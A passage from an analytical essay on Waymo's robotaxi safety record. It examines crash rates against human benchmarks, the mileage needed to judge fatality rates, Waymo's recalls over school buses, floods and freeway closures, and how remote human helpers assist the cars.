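The rise from 92 to 95 percent reflects a count of serious crashes that stayed at about three while the mileage grew. For March, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes than expected, which again implies about 50 expected and three observed. In the 100 million miles from January to June 2026, the cars apparently had no new serious crashes. At their earlier rate they would have had about 1.8, and the chance of none would be about 17 percent, so the rise may not mean the cars became safer. Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so the recent count may still increase.

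Each release adds new miles to all the old ones, so a recent change would hardly show in the totals. Subtracting one release from the next isolates the new miles. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the March release gave 306 fewer airbag crashes and 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The 50.7 million miles driven from April to June therefore account for 51 of the airbag crashes avoided and 134 of the injury crashes avoided. Over those miles, Waymo's cars had about 80 percent fewer airbag crashes and 83 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same reductions as before.

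A steady figure over six months is consistent with drive/fail/fix. In Hutter's model with b = 2, the 59 percent increase in total miles since December would cut failures by only about 21 percent. Waymo's cars had roughly 28 injury crashes between April and June, and there could easily have been five more or five fewer by chance.

Older releases are hard to compare with current ones because the definitions changed. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023. The current figure is 0.67. In January 2025, Waymo began to include injuries of unknown severity mentioned in crash descriptions and to weight the benchmark by district (Waymo, 2025). The wider definition may account for all of the apparent worsening.

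The IIHS study, which used one method throughout, found that Waymo's police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, with drops of about 40 percent in both Phoenix and San Francisco. If the true rate had stayed the same, a drop at least as large as the overall one would occur about one time in ten. Injury crashes fell from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles. A drop at least that large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, but the figures rest on only 14 crashes. The cars may therefore have improved quickly at first, but the evidence is weak.

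The rate might also stop falling because other drivers cause most of the crashes that remain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in a further 12, somebody ran into a moving Waymo. The other six crashes fit none of these descriptions.

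In Waymo's own breakdown, its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Those rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. A car that handled every rare situation perfectly would still get hit from behind at traffic lights, so a flat crash rate at this level is weak evidence about whether the cars are still learning to handle such situations.

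### Fatal crashes and the miles needed to judge them

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to compare them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, calculated how much. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no worse than F, testers need enough miles that a car with rate F would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

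(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they match this rate, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe in this way before selling rides in them.

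They were right about the order of events, since Waymo's fleet now covers 275 million miles in about 16 months only because it already carries passengers. It would have passed the mark in July 2026, but not with a clean record. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that a speeding vehicle ran into a line of stopped cars in San Francisco in January 2025, hitting an empty Waymo and killing a person in another car. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash report in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after a passing car hit him and drove off. Both should be among Waymo's three serious crashes. Neither description suggests that the Waymo misinterpreted a rare situation.

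Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths regardless of who caused them, so it includes these two. With two fatal crashes, the distance needed roughly doubles to 578 million miles. The human rate given earlier, one vehicle in a fatal crash per 59 million miles, is a fairer comparison for a fleet. At that rate, human drivers would average 4.6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, and a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have two or fewer about 16 percent of the time. Waymo's record on fatal crashes is encouraging but inconclusive, and the company itself says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths. The national rate also includes driving on freeways and country roads, where Waymo's cars have seldom or never driven.

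A third death followed in August, outside the period and areas of the June data. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported that another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo, which slowed before the impact. Few engineers would have listed this situation in advance, but a very similar crash had happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A car from Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown in front of it, then dragged her along the road.

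Measuring the fatality rate precisely takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it within 20 percent, testers would need to observe about (1.96/0.2)^2 = 96 deaths. At the human rate that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years at Waymo's current pace.

### Making rare events happen more often

Accelerated testing is meant to avoid this wait by filling a simulation with dangerous behaviour and then correcting for how unusual that behaviour is. In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a version in *Nature* that used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach simulated drivers when to make a dangerous move against the car under test. Following their "curse of rarity" argument, they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They also ran a real car on test tracks among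 simulated traffic. They reported that the method reduced the driving needed to evaluate a car by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

The correction is a standard technique called importance sampling. Let p be the probability of a sequence of events in real traffic and q its probability in the simulation. The real crash rate is then

crash rate = average over simulated runs of (1 if the run ends in a crash, otherwise 0) × p/q

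Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles on real roads and once every 10 miles in the simulation. Each resulting crash in the simulation then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. At the top speed-up of 100,000, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would fall to 2,750 miles.

The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of p, the model of real traffic. Researchers can estimate how often drivers cut in, because it happens often enough to count. They have little basis for estimating how often a worker holds a stop sign by the pole or a collision throws a pedestrian into the next lane. If the model leaves out a situation, the simulation never produces it, and nothing in the estimated crash rate shows that it is missing. Accelerated testing can therefore be much faster than road driving at measuring how well a car handles known rare situations, but it doesn't help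 find unknown ones.

In a simpler form of simulation, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But a machine might fail in situations where humans seldom do, and a set of human crashes contains few of those situations.

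### Other fleets

No other company's crash record allows a comparison like Waymo's. The federal reports for 2021 to 2024 include 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes driverless mileage. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period IIHS studied. It files crash reports under the same rules, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from them without the matching driverless mileage. Even with that mileage, Tesla's early rides would be hard to compare with Waymo's because a Tesla employee sat in the car and could stop it.

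*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file reports, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. This can show whether a fleet has an unusual share of intersection crashes, for example. But a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the crash rates of Waymo, Cruise and human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, using mileage that California's regulators had collected from Cruise. Waymo crashed less often than the human drivers over about a million driverless miles, while Cruise crashed much more often than the human drivers over about three-quarters of a million. Both companies had large fleets, good sensors and the same streets to learn from, so Waymo's record is evidence of what engineering can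 achieve but doesn't guarantee that another company will achieve it.

### Objections to the record

Sceptics point out that Waymo chose easy conditions. Its cars work in areas that the company has mapped in detail, and none of the five areas in the data gets much snow. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The benchmark partly accounts for this by using human drivers in the same areas on similar roads, so the cars seem to be safer where they drive.

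If the general-reasoning view is right, failures should jump in each new city, so new cities are a partial test of it. In Atlanta, the newest area in the data, Waymo's cars had 87 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over 8.6 million miles. In Austin, they had 84 percent fewer over 21 million miles. Crashes, at least, did not jump, but both cities are warm and resemble the earlier ones more than a snowy or very differently run city would.

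The record also belongs to the cars and their remote staff together, and crash data alone cannot show how many failures those people prevented.

Another worry is that Waymo analyses its own safety, but federal law requires the crash reports, and IIHS got a similar result with its own method. Insurance claims, which depend partly on who was to blame, were also less frequent than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Property-damage claims were 88 percent lower than for human drivers and injury claims 92 percent lower. Compared with newer cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent. All these studies rely on Waymo for the mileage, but Waymo would have to be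 overstating it more than fivefold for an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes to be no reduction at all.

Only about half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had anyone in them. This must account for some of the reduction in injuries, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. But it cannot explain why crashes that set off airbags fell by the same 82 percent, since a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

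The most serious limitation of crash records as evidence about rare cases is that little of a car's behaviour ends in a crash that is counted. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Two minutes later an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

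The car failed in an unfamiliar situation, and its response helped cause an injury. But Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't list untouched vehicles either. The rule is fair to both Waymo and human drivers, but it excludes some of the crashes that a badly chosen stop can cause.

Other failures hurt nobody and do not appear in crash records. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists an open case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026.

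## Recalls and stoppages: a record of rare cases

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the Austin case that the NTSB is investigating, and in December 2025 the company issued a recall over the problem. Recalls reveal more about how a car handles unusual situations than crash counts do, because the company has to tell NHTSA what went wrong and how it fixed the problem. US law requires this report for any defect the company judges to affect safety, even one it has already repaired, as NBC Washington explained in *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

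Waymo owns all its cars and fixes them remotely with new software, so a recall need not take any car off the road. The number of vehicles in a recall is roughly the size of the driverless fleet and doesn't indicate how serious the fault is. Over eight recalls, the number grew from 444 in February 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026.

### A towed truck, a pole and some gates

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind wrongly predicted the pickup's path and hit it at low speed. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo began releasing corrected software nine days after the collisions. Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

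The next recall, of 672 vehicles, followed a May 2024 collision in which a car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that had to coincide. The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge around it. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much a collision would matter. The pole was in the car's path, and nothing else nearby gave the car a reason to steer away. Engineers changed the software and the map in just over two weeks.

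Waymo took longer to fix its cars' collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven such collisions since December 2022, and Waymo then reported nine more, the last in December 2024. The cars had detected some barriers badly and responded badly to others, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo had updated the software in every car by 26 December 2024 and recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. It claimed only that the new software had made such collisions much less likely.

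Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver by the end of 2024, so 16 collisions is about one every 3 million miles, or more than three human lifetimes of driving. None of Waymo's later recalls concerns gates, poles or towed vehicles.

### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that used a new method to predict the behaviour of other road users. Cars running this software sometimes stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing because the software had determined that they were blocking the bus. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and by 17 November they had updated every car to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which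 covers 3,067 vehicles, the company linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

This explanation doesn't fit all the incidents. The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first event it caused to 22 September. But Atlanta's school district had reported cases since May, six by November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's cases began in the first week of classes in August. In the Atlanta case that started the federal investigation, NHTSA says the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and passed in front of it. The stop arms fold out on the driver's side, so the bus may have hidden them from the car.

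Austin's school district was unusually well placed to help because its buses carry cameras that record every vehicle that passes illegally. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports 24 violations since the start of the school year by cars running Waymo's software. Four of them, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, came after the November software change. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo said it had met the district and worked with it to collect data on different patterns of bus lights in different conditions, and that its cars had improved.

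On 29 March 2026, WIRED reported that this effort had not worked. Koopman cites the report as evidence that retraining can fail even when engineers know exactly which situation to train on. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to turn camera images into driving decisions, because engineers may then struggle to find the examples that will correct an unwanted behavior. This explanation only partly fits Waymo's account, since the company blamed a conflict between two of its software's goals and fixed it by ranking them.

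The violation on 12 January followed a remote worker's mistake, which better training of the car would not have prevented. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, summarized in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, so the mistake was not unique to machines.

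An assistant police chief for the district also compared Waymo with human drivers. The district had issued more than 7,000 citations, and about 98 percent of the people who got one in the first semester did not get a second. A correction should stop a fleet from repeating a mistake at least as well as a fine stops a person, but the comparison is unfair to Waymo because its software drives many cars and meets far more school buses than any one person does. A fair comparison would use violations per stopped bus, and nobody has published that figure.

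The failures may since have stopped. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes the company as saying that its cars had received no citations since March 2026. Austin alone had four violations between the November 2025 fix and mid-January, or about two a month. At that rate, it would have had about ten more in the roughly five months of school between March and early November. Even so, on 9 November NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had been adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. If the cars now stop reliably, Waymo needed several months and more than one attempt to fix the problem.

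### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

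A flood ought to be easier for a car to notice than a sign held by a worker, and this car did notice the flood. Koopman's stop-or-ask approach needs both a reliable alarm and a proper response to it, and on fast roads the right response is not obvious. The car on US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge contributed to a crash by stopping.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 vehicles away from fast roads that were likely to flood. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix in November.

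### Freeway construction and closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that the edge cases on freeways "are different". Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, gave construction and police activity as examples, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars did much the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone or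 had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June, it installed new software that was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

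The problem came back in the autumn. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

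On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped driving on freeways in other states too. It filed another recall on 19 November, this time for all 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no software remedy yet, and reported that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

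### An officer out of sight

The other recall filed that day concerned police hand signals. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, gives the most detailed account. On 8 May 2026 an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

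In 2017 Brooks doubted that a deep-learning network could follow a police officer's directions at all. This car recognized the signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of view. The lapse fits well with Mitchell's argument about common sense. Waymo finished sending out its correction on 6 November, so it is too early to know whether it has worked.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and blocked traffic across the city. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida discusses the incident with Koopman, who regards stopping properly at a single dead traffic light as the least a robotaxi should be able to do. He is concerned about all the lights failing together. If 98 percent of cars cope, 20 cars in a fleet of 1,000 are still stuck in the road during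 an emergency.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event makes many copies of a system fail at once. Human drivers react to a dead traffic light in different ways, so a few get stuck while most find a way through. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so they may all need human help at the same time.

Failure rates per mile hide this kind of event. Waymo's fleet had driven about 171 million rider-only miles by the end of that month. If 500 cars stalled, that would be one stall every 340,000 miles, or more than 99.999% of miles without a stall. Those stalls would hardly matter if they were spread over several years, but on one day in one city they could keep ambulances from getting through.

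Smaller examples appear throughout the recalls. Two cars hit the same towed pickup, and seven drove into closed lanes on the same day in May. A correction can go to every car in a fleet, but only after engineers have written and tested it. Until then, each car is as likely as the one before it to make the same mistake.

Disasters also offer very few chances to learn through drive/fail/fix. Koopman proposes a full rehearsal of a large emergency in San Francisco, much like those the US aviation regulator requires airports to hold every three years. Airports use these exercises to find faulty assumptions, such as a wrong telephone number for a hospital. A simulation would probably miss these because its builders make the same assumptions.

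### Sorting the cases

Few of these situations were rare. The towed pickup and the power cut across much of a city were unusual, but cars in Austin and Atlanta pass school buses every school day, and lane closures are a normal part of freeway driving.

| Situation | How common it is | What the cars got wrong | Whether it returned after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed at an angle | Very rare | Predicting its path | No later recall |
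| Pole in an alley | Ordinary object, rare combination | Judging whether hitting it mattered | No later recall |
| Chains and gates | Common | Detecting them or responding to them | No later recall |
| Stopped school buses | Common | Choosing between two aims | Yes |
| Flooded fast roads | Occasional, often forecast | Deciding what to do after detecting water | Yes |
| Freeway construction and closed lanes | Common | Recognizing closures and giving them priority | Yes, twice |
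| Officer's hand signal | Fairly common | Treating the order as still in force | Too early to tell |
| City-wide power cut | Rare | Coping when many traffic lights fail at once | Unknown |

Koopman counts all of these as edge cases, because he treats any mistake not caused by broken equipment as a sign that the car lacked training for the situation. By that definition, a car can't fail in a situation it has trained on well, but the school buses suggest that it can. The cars had features for priority vehicles before the August 2025 update, and those features did not cause this behaviour. The update made the cars worse in a situation they already met often. Hutter's learner can't fail like this because it never forgets a case it has stored, so the theory of heavy tails leaves out one way real cars fail.

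Better detection would have helped with the gates and some of the construction zones. It would not have helped the car in the flood, which had already detected the water, or the cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on. In these cases, and in the case of the hidden officer, the cars detected what mattered but responded wrongly, which is the kind of mistake the general-reasoning view predicts.

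Yet the corrections can be simple. Learner drivers memorize rules such as "stay put until the bus turns off its lights" and "an order to stop holds until the officer releases you". Supporters of general reasoning would reply that such rules are easy to write after a failure has shown the need for them. A person who had never heard the second rule would probably still wait, because she would know the officer was still there.

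The last column gives the general-reasoning view its best support. Physical obstacles have not led to another recall, whereas failures to understand a situation or judge danger tended to recur. This could be partly because the later failures happened in a much larger fleet, which had more chances to repeat them. Outsiders may also have been more likely to notice them, since school buses carry cameras and construction zones have workers and police, whereas Waymo may be the only one to know when a car bumps into a chain in an empty car park.

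### Whether the returning failures count against drive/fail/fix

Waymo twice tried to stop its cars from driving into freeway construction zones, but it happened again after each attempt. How much this counts against the method depends partly on whether the cars failed for the same reason each time. In April they drove past ramp signs, and in May they passed between cones. Waymo attributed the autumn incidents to "unusual circumstances" and has not published a detailed cause. Each correction may have fixed the fault that prompted it but left others that cause the same error.

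The school buses show this more clearly. The cars passed stopped buses because of a conflict between two aims, a wrong answer from a person, and perhaps a bus that hid its own stop arms. Because the causes differ, these are at least two failure classes and probably three. Supporters of the engineering view hope that one fix will cover many situations that look different, but these situations looked the same and needed several fixes.

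It is also unclear whether the June software reduced the number of construction incidents, because the earlier rate depends on when the count starts. The 13 incidents listed in the June recall fell within about five weeks, or 2.5 a week. The 11 from the autumn are the only ones reported in the nearly 20 weeks after freeway driving resumed, or about 0.6 a week. By that count the rate fell by more than three quarters, but the first period starts with an incident, which exaggerates its rate. If the count starts with the launch of public freeway rides in November 2025, the earlier rate is about 0.5 a week, and the fix appears to have achieved nothing. The number of freeway miles in each period would settle the matter, but Waymo has not published it.

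The record is therefore strong evidence against the assumption that a repair works the first time. By Bishop and Bloomfield's limit, needing three attempts at each repair instead of one would mean roughly three times as many failures before reaching the same reliability, which would delay progress but not prevent it. It would be evidence against drive/fail/fix itself if cars kept entering closed lanes at the same rate per freeway mile after many more corrections.

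Waymo's managers named construction and police activity on the day freeway service began, or shortly before, and the cars still failed in both. The freeway cases undermine the excuse that progress is slow because nobody can prepare for the unknown, since a company can know that a class of situations exists and still be far from handling it.

### What the recalls leave out

The Good-Turing estimate, the share of failures that are the only one of their kind, varies widely with what one counts. If the two freeway recalls are the same kind, six of the eight recalls are unique, which suggests a 75 percent chance that the next recall will concern something new. But each recall groups similar incidents, so a kind can appear twice only if a fix has failed, and the estimate would be high for almost any company.

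Counting incidents gives a much lower figure. The recalls and news reports describe about 59:

- 24 in freeway construction zones or closed lanes
- 16 collisions with chains or gates
- 12 citations for passing school buses that Waymo linked to its software fault
- 3 in floods
- 2 with the towed pickup
- 1 with the pole
- 1 with the hidden officer

Only the last two kinds occurred once, so the estimate is about 3 percent. This is too low, because a failure that happens once often doesn't lead to a recall. *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*, from FOX 11, mentions one such case, in which a Waymo drove through a police standoff while officers had their guns drawn. The estimate rises to about 10 percent if we add this case, the power cut, the routing error on US 101 and the disruption at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. These estimates are not very reliable,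 because the incidents span several versions of the software and many happened in groups, but they do suggest that Waymo's publicly known problems are mostly repeats.

Recalls undercount failures for other reasons. A company reports a defect only if it decides that the defect affects safety, and a car that merely blocks a street may not qualify. Many failures also go unseen. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a single televised incident. It noted that Waymo's cars drove 2 million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, as NPR reported in *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). 19 examples soon emerged from the Austin school district's cameras.

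More driving brings more recalls even if the cars are improving. Waymo filed two recalls in about its first 50 million driverless miles, to the end of 2024, or one per 25 million miles. It filed two more in 2025 over about 120 million miles, or one per 60 million. In 2026 it had filed four by 20 November, over roughly 180 million miles if the fleet kept up its pace of 4 million a week, or one per 45 million. Eight recalls are too few to show a trend in the rate, but the yearly count has gone up.

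In Hutter's model, new kinds of failure can become rarer per mile even as engineers see more of them each week. If b is 2, the chance that the next mile brings a new kind of failure is inversely proportional to the square root of total mileage. Waymo's total rose from about 100 million miles to 271 million between July 2025 and June 2026, which would cut that chance by 39 percent. But the fleet's weekly mileage doubled over that period, so engineers would have seen about 21 percent more new kinds of failure each week.

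The number of crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Regulators and residents mostly react to the number of incidents. Waymo's fleet grew about tenfold between its first recall and its latest, so if each car drives as much as before, the company needs an extra nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in incidents per mile, to keep that number from rising.

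## Asking for help, stopping and backup systems

A company whose cars keep mishandling unusual situations can try to make those situations harmless instead of getting the cars to handle them correctly. In Koopman's stop-or-ask view, a car can be safe if it detects when it can't handle a situation and then asks a person for help or stops. Engineers can also add a backup system that works when the first one fails. How many nines of reliability these protections add depends largely on how often they fail in the same situations as the car.

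### What remote helpers do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how remote workers help their vehicles. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. He gave an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck benefits from human judgement. Aurora's remote workers can only give information and advice. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

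Waymo described a similar arrangement in its letter to Markey. Its helpers wait in a pool and take the next request from any car, instead of watching particular cars, and they usually finish within seconds. Sometimes they just check whether a car is empty or clean, and sometimes they suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps control while it waits and can reject the advice.

Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained helper move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. By February nobody had used it outside training. Tesla lets its helpers take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

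### How often cars ask

The most detailed figures come from Cruise in 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that people were helping the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time, and the company said a help session typically began every four to five miles, Gizmodo reported. Cruise had one helper for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

These figures are consistent with each other. At 15 miles an hour, a car takes 18 minutes to cover four and a half miles, so an average session would last between 22 and 43 seconds. A helper responsible for 15 to 20 such cars would be busy 30 to 80 percent of the time.

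The New York Times had reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles and that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle, in an article reproduced on Nexa (2023), a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin. The staffing figure covers all operations staff, so it doesn't contradict the number of helpers. Vogt replied that the cars often asked for help before they were certain they needed it, and that many sessions ended before a person had looked, according to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023).

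Waymo's public figures cover staffing. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per helper, more than twice as many as at Cruise, but it includes the many cars that are parked or charging at any moment. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 4 million miles a week would keep only about 1,190 cars moving at once, or 17 per helper.

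The staffing figures are consistent with very frequent requests. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars drive for about 200,000 hours a week if they average 20 miles an hour. The helpers could therefore be assisting up to 6 percent of the time, which is more than Cruise reported. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could handle one request for about every three miles driven. Waymo's actual rate may be far lower, since a company needs spare helpers for busy periods.

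All seven companies refused to disclose how often people step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo told Markey that improvements had "materially reduced" requests for help per mile and that it expected the rate to keep falling, but it withheld the numbers as trade secrets. It also said that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a person answers. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey then asked NHTSA to investigate.

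So outsiders cannot check whether help per mile is falling towards zero, as the engineering view predicts, or levelling off. A plateau would also be hard to interpret, because a company may stop reducing the rate when the savings are small, even if its engineers know how to reduce it. Vogt wrote that Cruise's 2 to 4 percent was already low enough that reducing it much further would save little money.

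### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that the safety of a car with remote help depends on getting four things right:

1. The car has to know when to ask.
2. The helper has to understand the scene, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request. A live picture of a pedestrian on the ground may not show whether the car hit them or they tripped.
3. The helper needs enough time and the means to act. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
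4. The helper must not make a dangerous mistake that the car cannot correct.

Koopman (2026) adds in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* that the car should reduce the risk before it calls for help, and that a skilled helper has to be free to answer.

A simple model shows why the first condition matters most. Let d be the rate at which a car meets situations that it would mishandle alone, s the share of those situations in which it asks for help, and e the share of its requests that end badly because the helper misunderstands, answers too late or makes a mistake. Then

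failures per mile = d × [(1 − s) + s × e]

Suppose a car meets such a situation once every 1,000 miles. If it asks for help in 99 percent of these situations and 1 percent of its requests end badly, it fails about once every 50,000 miles, so remote help adds 1.7 nines. If it asks in only 90 percent of them, it fails about once every 9,200 miles. Perfect helpers would improve that only to once every 10,000 miles, because they can't help when the car doesn't ask.

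In the model, e is fixed, but it rises when many cars request help at once. Seventy helpers who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute, so if 1,000 cars requested help at the same time, the last would wait about seven minutes. During the San Francisco power cut, a backlog of requests left Waymo's cars blocking traffic, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*.

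The fourth condition failed in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a helper's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus. The helper worked in Novi, Michigan, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This makes it less likely that the helper lacked a US driving licence or saw a delayed picture. Markey's office had wondered about both possibilities because about half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines.

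All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do this when its own sensors contradict the advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross. But the car in Austin asked about the bus's signals because it was unsure of them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Koopman makes the same point about a car that asks whether a traffic light is red.

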